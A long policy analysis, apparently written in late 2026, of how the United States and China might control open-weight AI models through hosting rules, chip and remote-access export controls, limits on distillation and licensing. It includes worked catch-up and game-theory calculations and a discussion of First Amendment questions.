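| Hosting providers abroad | Block payments and press their governments to help | Countries that refuse |
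| Criminals | Add another charge after an arrest | Anyone already willing to break the law |

The first three rows cover most ordinary use, so a ban could greatly reduce the number of Americans who rely on Chinese models. That would lower the risk of hidden flaws in software that hospitals and banks use, but it would do much less about misuse, as Amodei has argued.

In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban on hosting DeepSeek would probably not have stopped an attacker who could run the model elsewhere. It might even have hindered a defender using the same model to find the weak points first.

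Even in the third row, inspectors would have to recognise a banned model. The House committees compare Chinese AI with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. Inspectors can find a radio on a mast, but a model can pass through several companies that each fine-tune and rename it, until the last one doesn't know where it came from. A ban would also need to say how much retraining turns a Chinese model into an American one, and any threshold would be partly arbitrary. Requiring companies to record a model's origin would make enforcement easier among honest companies and help them replace a model that turned out to have a flaw.

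### Hosting and the size of Kimi K3

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. One chokepoint is the hardware needed to run the largest models, because few people own machines with enough memory.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, which is half a byte, the weights need

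2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

A common type of accelerator, the chip that runs large models, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 1,400 gigabytes of weights takes at least 18 accelerators. The practical number is higher because Moonshot's published files total 1.56 terabytes, which would take 20, and the chips also need working memory for each conversation. Data centres usually buy accelerators in machines of eight, so a realistic installation would have three machines, with 24 accelerators in total.

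Most people who want to use K3 will therefore rent it from a hosting provider. A government can order providers to drop the model, or let them keep it on condition that they check customers, keep records and block attacks. The second approach would restore some of the monitoring that is lost when a developer publishes its weights, and honest users could keep using the model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims and recognise the strong position of firms that provide access to models.

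A company that sells answers from K3 knows which model it is running, but one that rents out bare machines may not know what its customers load onto them. Renting 24 accelerators at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day. A criminal gang could pay that for a week, so a rule that covered only the sale of answers would leave an affordable way around it.

In its January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected cloud providers, in some cases, to ask whether a customer intended to export a model's weights and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. Regulators could require providers to ask similar questions of anyone renting enough machines to run K3. Criminals would lie, but false answers and unusual payments would at least leave records. Inspecting customers' files would be more reliable, but it would expose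 the trade secrets of every legitimate customer.

Some users can also avoid renting. Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two high-end Apple desktops. K3 has 3.4 times as many parameters, so by the same ratio seven such computers could hold it, though they would run it slowly. That would be a serious drawback for a company with thousands of customers, but much less of one for an attacker who can leave the machines running overnight.

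Smaller models weaken the control further. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone require:

| Model | Parameters | Memory | Accelerators with 80 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 GB | 6 |
| Imaginary model distilled from K3 | 70 billion | 35 GB | 1 |
| Smaller imaginary model distilled from K3 | 8 billion | 4 GB | None, since a good laptop is enough |

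One group with access to K3 could train the 70-billion-parameter model on K3's answers and publish the result, which everyone else could then run without a hosting provider. The trained model would be weaker than K3, probably most of all at long tasks such as attacking a whole network, but it might be good enough for simpler crimes. Compressing K3 itself to 2 bits per parameter would halve the minimum hardware needed to run it, to 9 accelerators, with some loss of quality.

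Controlling hosting can make the largest open models more expensive to misuse and delay their use by people with little money. It can't prevent the models from spreading, and the delay for any particular ability ends once a small model has it. A regulator that relied on controlling hosting would need to regularly test the strongest small models as well as the largest ones.

### Whether weights are speech

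A law against publishing weights, or downloading them from China, would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects the freedom to publish and to receive information. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections in case they are.

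Supporters of free-speech protection for weights can point out that weights are information that researchers publish and study. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, federal courts treated source code as speech even though it also makes a computer do something. But programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas training produces weights that no one can follow like a program. A court might decide that publishing weights is closer to giving away a machine than to explaining how one works.

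Even if a court decided that weights are speech, the government could still win, depending largely on its reason for the restriction. A ban on models because they repeat Beijing's view of Taiwan would target ideas, and courts rarely uphold such laws. Courts would probably apply a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny, to a ban on models that can build working cyberattacks, because it would target what the models do. Under that test, the government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than it needs to.

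Under that test, the availability of other models would matter in court. If an equally capable model were already free to download, the government would have trouble showing that withholding another one protected anyone. A developer would cite evidence like Anthropic's finding that other models could reproduce the exploit from Amazon's report.

Licensing raises a further problem because it requires permission before publication, which American courts distrust more than punishment afterwards. The leading case on procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a system for censoring films. If courts applied the same standard to weights, a licensing scheme would need at least:

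- a precise definition of the dangerous abilities that justify refusal, so that officials can't reject a model because they dislike its developer
- a short, fixed deadline for the government to approve the release or go to court
- a duty on the government to prove that it may block publication
- a quick final decision by a judge

The June directive had none of these features. It came in a confidential letter that gave Anthropic no details of the security concern and set no date for a decision. Anthropic was selling access to a service, so the rules on prior permission may not have applied. A similar letter to a developer about to publish its weights would be much harder to defend.

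The safeguards would also make a licensing scheme less effective. If testers found worrying signs on the last day of the review, the government would have to go to court with incomplete evidence or allow a release it could not reverse. Judges might allow more time than they would for a film, since the possible harm is much greater, but no developer could be sure of that in advance.

A ban on Chinese models would raise a question about Americans' right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from other countries. But in January 2025 it upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, mainly because of the data the app collected about Americans. That reasoning would apply well to a chatbot running on servers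 in China but poorly to weights downloaded onto an American company's own computers, where the model can run without sending anything to the developer. The government would have to rely on other dangers, such as hidden behaviour or hacking ability, and explain why an American open model with the same ability remained legal.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most sanctions, bars the president from using it to restrict informational materials. Legion made a similar argument about Fable in its lawsuit. If weights count as informational materials, this limit might protect free downloads, but not the revenue-sharing deals that Moonshot wants with American cloud companies.

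## Limits on chips and distillation

Chips raise few of these free-speech questions, and nobody can copy one over the internet. A government that can't recall a finished model can instead try to restrict what developers need to build one: advanced chips and, for distillation, access to stronger models. In his July statement, Amodei asked for limits on both.

Chips are a better point of control during training than afterwards. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators to train, but only a few to run. A small number of factories make nearly all high-end chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and machinery. Officials can monitor those companies much more easily than they can monitor everyone who might download a model.

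### The catch-up formula

A shortage of chips delays a developer but doesn't stop it for good, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose the leader trains a model with an amount of compute C, and the amount needed for the same capability then falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a follower needs only C/g^t. If the follower has a fraction f of the leader's compute, it catches up when C/g^t = fC, which gives

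t = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

With f = 0.1 and g = 3, the wait is about 2.1 years. If distillation cuts the compute needed fivefold, the follower's effective share rises from a tenth to a half, and the wait drops to ln(2)/ln(3) = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. These numbers are illustrative.

The formula assumes that the follower's compute budget stays fixed, but real budgets change. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 each year, and the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the follower's compute grows by a factor h each year, the wait becomes ln(1/f)/ln(gh). With h = 2.5, the wait without distillation falls from 25 months to 14. Chip controls can lengthen the wait by taking away compute that a developer already has or by slowing the growth of its supply.

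Halving a follower's compute adds 7.6 months to the wait if g is 3, but only 3.6 months if g is 10, so the value of chip controls depends heavily on g.

### How fast efficiency improves

Nobody knows g well, because measuring it requires comparing models from different years, which were usually tested on different benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) solved part of this problem by applying the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They estimated that models were becoming more efficient somewhat faster than earlier studies had found.

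*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three estimates of g. In the first, the compute needed halves every eight months, so g is about 2.8. The second is about 3, and the third, a 2025 guess by Amodei, is about 4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6.

Other estimates are far outside that range. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets about 1.6 when the training data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and gets about 60. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, replying to *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, calls 60 an overestimate but thinks 3 is too low because it leaves out distillation and the later stages of training.

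Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that g is several times a year and possibly ten or more, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. With f = 0.1 and a fixed budget, the waits in months are:

| Estimate | g | Without distillation | If distillation cuts the need fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 59 | 18 |
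| Illustration above | 3 | 25 | 7.6 |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| Epoch AI's higher figure | 10 | 12 | 3.6 |
| MIRI | 60 | 6.7 | Partly counted already |

The last cell has no number because MIRI's estimate comes from finished models, some of which probably owe their low training compute to distillation. Applying the fivefold cut would count the effect of distillation twice. Epoch AI suspects that most of the efficiency gains come from better data, which can include answers from a stronger model, so the effects of distillation and efficiency gains are hard to separate in the other rows too.

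The formula may also overstate how much developers with few chips gain from algorithmic progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as the compute budget grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a single improvement saves more and more compute as everyone trains bigger models, which researchers can mistake for a steady flow of new ideas. If so, a developer whose compute budget stays small would gain much less each year than g implies, and chip controls would delay it for longer.

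### The remote-access rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but until recently Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that chips rented this way could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026).

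A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. BIS (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The rule therefore covers a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore.

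The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) converts this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips to serve a local bank needs a licence before renting them to a Chinese developer above the limit. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

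The rule separately requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It describes these countries as presenting a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

BIS had long held that using software remotely is not an export. The new rule mostly avoids that question because the condition applies to the chip. A bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House but not the Senate.

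The limit leaves room for a fairly large training run. Assuming an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 750 of them could repeat DeepSeek V3's training run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in about four months. That much computing would not be enough to train today's leading models, but a Chinese company could still use such a cluster for distillation and fine-tuning.

### Early effects on Chinese developers

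Reports of the rule's effects appeared a week after it came into force and rely on anonymous sources. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. It had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one person said the rule could push the launch into early 2027 or later. If Moonshot loses all its computing power abroad, it expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027.

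The rule is very unlikely to have caused GLM-5.5 to miss its November release, since it took effect only on November 19 and gave existing services 90 days. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The other delays are forecasts, and companies that want Washington to relax a rule have a reason to complain about it.

Still, the forecasts are plausible, especially for Moonshot, which rents computing power abroad to train its models. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has been looking for more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay Tencent's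 next models.

The catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of the delay from losing compute. With g = 3, a developer that loses a third of its compute reaches a given capability 4.4 months later, and one that loses three quarters reaches it 15 months later.

If a company makes a major release every twelve months instead of every six, the average lag also grows by three months, unless another company publishes a better open model in between.

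On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters and a new design that the company says lets it match models three to four times as large.

### Smuggling and earlier controls

Chinese companies built leading open-weight models despite the earlier controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data, and concludes that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. It also says that chip smuggling is reportedly widespread and that Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serve as grey markets.

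Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese customers, is the best-known suspected case. The US Justice Department is criminally investigating the company, which may have diverted Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia. The US Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia did not put the company on its "no sell" list until June 2025.

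A control on chip exports can stop most shipments and still fail to stop one determined developer. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion. If chips worth a tenth of that had gone to China, at an assumed $40,000 each, China would have received 30,000 chips, enough to train a frontier model by Barnett's figures.

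Some of the Chinese progress that critics cite as proof that the controls don't work depended on the very chips the controls cover. The Information, cited by KIberblick, reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for the development of Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 is therefore good evidence that the old controls leaked, but it does little to show that a developer can do without advanced chips. Nobody knows how far Chinese models would have come without the controls.

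American policy has also been inconsistent. The Trump administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 chips and put a 25% tariff on them. By 19 November, Nvidia was "no longer shipping" them to China. Each relaxation lets Chinese companies stock up before the next restriction.

### The dispute over distillation

Chip controls affect how much compute a developer has, and distillation reduces how much it needs. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on what they call "industrial-scale" distillation of American models by Chinese companies. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the developers' terms and often through resellers. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew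 about it.

Some details in the advisory are odd. The agencies allege that DeepSeek had distilled a list of models by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Moonshot's supposed sources include the smaller gpt-oss model, which OpenAI gives away. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days when K3 launched, so its answers could probably have influenced only the last stages of training. None of this refutes the main charge, and Anthropic separately linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot.

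Chinese universities have used distillation on a much smaller scale. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and put together 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which described this case among many others and found that distillation had spread from universities to ordinary industrial use. Beijing encourages distillation but does not tell companies to use American models. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced chips.

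American developers have responded by looking for accounts that seem to be collecting training data, and by making their models' answers harder to use for training other models. The advisory recommends both measures, and recommends that companies share what they find, because one campaign may be spread across several providers. These measures could inconvenience honest customers whose heavy use looks suspicious.

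The safeguards appear to be having some effect. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that they had slowed its work. But the company then turned to models from Google and Meta, Constantin reported. A developer that wants to distil needs only one good model with weak protection, so two careful companies can't solve the problem alone. And if a strong American model has open weights, as Muse Spark Open does, a Chinese company can collect its answers on its own machines, where the American developer can't see what it is doing.

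China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies over distillation. Chinese officials had been more flexible in talks in July, when they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

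The ministry is right that distillation is legal and common. Meta, for instance, made Muse Glimmer by distilling its own model. But the advisory is about companies that allegedly distilled other companies' models after agreeing not to, or after hiding who they were.

### How much of the short lag distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

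The measured lag can't show how much distillation helps. If f = 0.1 and g = 3, distillation would have to cut the compute needed about sevenfold to produce a four-month lag. But if Chinese developers have 30% of the leader's compute (f = 0.3) and g = 10, the lag is about six months without any distillation. Nobody outside the companies knows f precisely. Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026) found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but companies can also spend investors' money on compute, so this ratio may differ from f.

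A better clue is that Kimi K3 did much worse at building cyberattacks than on general benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that distillation from Claude would produce this gap, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and so keep those answers out of the training data. That explanation fits the evidence, but the gap may also exist because open models tend to be weaker on long, difficult tasks of every kind, including those that filters don't block.

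If the first explanation is right, a closed developer's filters protect its own service and also keep dangerous skills out of models distilled from it. Researchers could test this by comparing K3 with closed models on long tasks that the filters allow. If K3 trailed just as badly on those, the filters would probably not be the cause.

The coming year could provide another test of how much distillation matters. If it matters a great deal, better safeguards should widen the Chinese models' lag. But the remote-access rule arrived at about the same time, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, those who emphasize chips and those who emphasize distillation could both cite the result as support.

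### What the controls can and can't slow down

Tighter limits on chips and distillation may well delay the strongest Chinese open-weight models by some months. The limits can't affect models that people have already downloaded, such as Kimi K3. They also don't apply to American developers such as Meta, so slowing Chinese developers would delay public access only until an American company published an equally capable model.

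A chip shortage might even give a Chinese developer more reason to publish its model. A company that lacks the machines to serve all its customers, as Moonshot did, loses little access revenue by letting others host the model.

Efficiency gains also weaken any fixed limit. The remote-access rule allows about 750 chips. If a training run takes 10,000 chips today, 750 will achieve the same result in 2.4 years if efficiency triples every year (g = 3), or in 13.5 months if it grows tenfold (g = 10). To keep up, BIS would have to lower the limit by a factor of g every year, which would bring more ordinary customers under the rule each time. Barnett expects controls on compute to become unworkable eventually, for example if a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model, and considers this kind of progress almost impossible to reverse.

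### China's own chip industry

Opponents of the controls also argue that they push China to make its own chips, which the United States could not control. Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run and says the industry is progressing very fast. Alibaba introduced a new AI chip in September, which its chief executive called the most powerful in China. Any company that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad might buy Chinese ones instead, and Moonshot already plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

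Supporters can reply that the push began years ago and China is still dependent. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, says Chinese AI firms still depend heavily on the most advanced Nvidia chips. Making such chips is among the most complex industrial processes, and new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature, according to Barnett. China would also have to replace foreign machinery and memory. Bills in the US Senate would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

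The reply is convincing for the next few years, when a delay of some months would have to prove useful. It is weaker over a longer period, because the controls guarantee demand for Chinese chipmakers, which gives them more money to improve. Z.ai's new data centre should provide early evidence. If a model trained there on Chinese chips keeps pace with those trained on Nvidia's, the controls will lose their effect sooner than their supporters assume.

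## China's draft controls and agreement between states

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so Beijing's decisions affect what people can freely download more than American rules on American developers do. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AKE's *China* (2026). A Chinese model was also the top open-weight model in early December.

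### Why Beijing has backed open weights

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains why China's government has encouraged companies to release powerful models openly, even though it censors the internet.

The first reason is a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5% of America's compute. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. Publishing a model lets developers elsewhere improve it on their own machines.

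Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, which can adapt their hardware to a model once they have its weights. Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that eight Chinese chipmakers were running DeepSeek's latest model on the day it came out this spring.

Open release can also give China influence abroad. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises developing countries access to AI. The same month, a Chinese official said that people had downloaded the country's open models more than 10 billion times, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Sharma argues that adopters come to depend on the next release more than on the model they already have. If so, Beijing gains from open release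 partly because it could stop future releases.

Finally, Chinese officials value independence from suppliers. A ministry, bank or army that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no company can cut off its access.

Beijing has been less worried about misuse than one might expect. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the hardware to run them at a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones. That was a reasonable point about Kimi K3, but it does not cover rented machines or smaller models distilled from K3. Dissent is also unlikely to prompt a clampdown on open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach many Chinese people online, with or without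 AI.

Official thinking began to shift this year. In May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of control at a meeting convened by a division of China's Supreme Court. Developers would file a notice for basic technology, undergo a security assessment for frontier technology, and in principle not publish technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar the release of any weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in software. By July, the Commerce Ministry was discussing limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, with options up to a ban on public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026).

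### The October draft

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export controls, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The Ministry of Commerce's announcement invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). Of the 40 technologies, the draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26. Companies cannot export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one, as CGTN (2025) explained when the ministries last revised the catalogue.

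The entries that matter most for open models are these:

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Using AI to generate and mutate malicious code | Prohibited |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited |
| High-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| Using AI to help find software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
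| Large models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category | Restricted |
| Core technology of the largest or best models | Restricted |

The two hacking entries come from the Commerce Ministry's answers to journalists, which the news site ifeng carried the same day. The others come from *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an analysis in a Chinese magazine. It gives three thresholds for the last row, and a model needs to meet only one: 10^26 operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten best models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but qualifies because it is in the top ten.

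Saillofest (2026), in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA*, cites a Bloomberg report that the ranking would use tests of both performance and safety. Any such ranking changes as competitors release models. A small model in ninth place would need a licence, but if two better models came out, it would drop to eleventh and no longer need one, even though its capabilities had not changed. This makes much more sense as a way to protect a technological lead than as a way to prevent misuse.

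The draft seems to have both aims. The ministry's spokesperson warned that "non-state actors" might obtain AI that writes malicious code and use it against critical infrastructure. But the magazine traces the draft largely to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April. Keeping companies like Manus in Chinese hands is a largely separate aim from preventing the misuse of downloaded models.

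### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

American export rules stop applying to weights once the developer publishes them, whereas the Chinese draft treats publishing a listed technology as an export. However, the spokesperson said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences and could in most cases proceed once they had reported the release. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) also describes open-source releases as eligible for this treatment. Models already in the public domain would stay outside the controls.

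So Moonshot could publish a successor to Kimi K3 with 3 trillion parameters if it filed the paperwork. It presumably could not publish a prohibited technology, since no licence exists for one. The spokesperson did not explain how this would apply to a general-purpose model that can both find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it. The developer could release such a model with an automatic licence if officials classed it as a tool for finding vulnerabilities, but officials could forbid the release if they classed it as a generator of malicious code. For the most capable models, this classification might matter more than all three thresholds.

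Under China's draft controls, Chinese companies would not need a licence to sell access to a restricted model through an API, an app or a website. Installing the model on computers abroad would count as an export and require a licence, which would be automatic in lower-risk cases such as a company's own overseas cloud. Beijing therefore proposes to regulate transfers of the technology but not the service, whereas Washington's June directive against Anthropic cut off the service.

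In its October piece *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS said the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. The shift is only potential because the rule, as drafted, would hardly slow a release. But officials would learn of each release, and they could later require real approval by withdrawing the automatic licences.

Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required companies to register with the ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of its owner. The rule applies until the final catalogue takes effect, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) notes that the rule also covers exports that companies had started but not finished.

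It is unclear whether a developer has to register before publishing weights, though registering would not mean asking permission. An open licence allows people abroad to use Chinese technology, which seems to fit the second case. But the form requires the recipient, the destination and the expected value, and a free download has no particular recipient and no price.

The ministries had not issued a final catalogue by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The previous revision went out for comment on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and became final about six months later, on 15 July. At the same pace, the new catalogue would become final in late April 2027.

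### Chinese releases before and after the draft

The draft would not apply to GLM-5.3, although some coverage links the two, because Z.ai published the model's weights in late August, well before the ministries acted.

GLM-5.3's test results do show why the hacking entries matter. Anthropic found that the model built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, while Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. EconoTimes reports that CAISI's combined benchmarks put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier. Z.ai said the model's hacking abilities grew faster than it expected in the later stages of training.

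Chinese companies have kept releasing models since the draft came out. Raschka dates Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights to 4 November, while the ministries were still taking comments. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which followed later that month, is well under the size limit, but the planned GLM-5.5 would exceed it. If Z.ai publishes GLM-5.5 after the catalogue becomes final, the release will test how automatic the licences are.

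### A payoff table for two states

Even a government that worries about misuse may hesitate to restrict its own companies, because a rival could publish an equally dangerous model and win their users.

Suppose countries X and Y each have a developer ready to publish an equally capable model. A country gains 6 points in influence, sales and outside improvements if only its own developer publishes, and 3 points if both do, because they share the users. Once either model is public, each country loses h points to misuse. The second release adds no harm, since people can already get the capability. If neither developer publishes, both countries score 0.

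| X | Y | Scores of X and Y if h = 5 | Scores of X and Y if h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts | Restricts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Restricts | Publishes | −5, 1 | −20, −14 |
| Publishes | Restricts | 1, −5 | −14, −20 |
| Publishes | Publishes | −2, −2 | −17, −17 |

When h is 5, X does better by publishing, whether or not Y does. If Y restricts, X scores 1 by publishing instead of 0. If Y publishes, X scores −2 instead of −5. Y faces the same choice, so both publish and score −2, though each would score 0 if both restricted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise won't solve it because each state gains by breaking the promise. A penalty of more than 1 point for publishing alone, such as lost chip supplies, might solve it, because each state would then do better to restrict as long as the other did.

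When h is 20, X still publishes if Y does, since the harm is done either way. But if Y restricts, X scores 0 by restricting and −14 by publishing. Game theorists call this an assurance game: each state wants to restrict if it is confident enough that the other will. If p is the chance that Y restricts, X should restrict when

p > 3 / (3 + h − 6)

An agreement requires less trust as the danger, h, increases. X needs to be 75% sure of Y at h = 7, but only 18% sure at h = 20.

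If h is below 3, both states are better off when both publish, so they have nothing to negotiate. For most open models today, h is probably below 3.

### Where cyberattacks and biological weapons fit

Hacking currently seems closer to the h = 5 column, because defenders can repair software quickly and governments with good hackers already have much of the ability. Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.3 despite the model's unexpected skill at hacking roughly fits the table. But h would rise above 6 if open models let ordinary gangs shut down hospitals and power stations in both countries.

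Biological weapons fit the other column better. A pandemic that starts in one country will reach the other, and neither state could win enough users to make up for the harm.

But h is the harm each government expects, and governments can disagree about it. Suppose a pandemic would reduce each state's payoff by 10,000 points. If X thinks a release has a 0.2% chance of causing one, its h is 20 and it will restrict if it trusts Y to do the same. If Y puts the chance at 0.02%, its h is 2 and it will publish whatever X does. Joint tests of what models can do in biology might achieve more than a general declaration, because they could bring the two estimates closer.

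The United States would also lose less than China from a mutual ban on publication, because the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models. If publishing alone were worth 2 points to the United States and 6 to China, then at h = 5 the United States would restrict publication if China did, but China would publish even if the United States restricted. China would probably ask for compensation, most obviously relief from chip controls.

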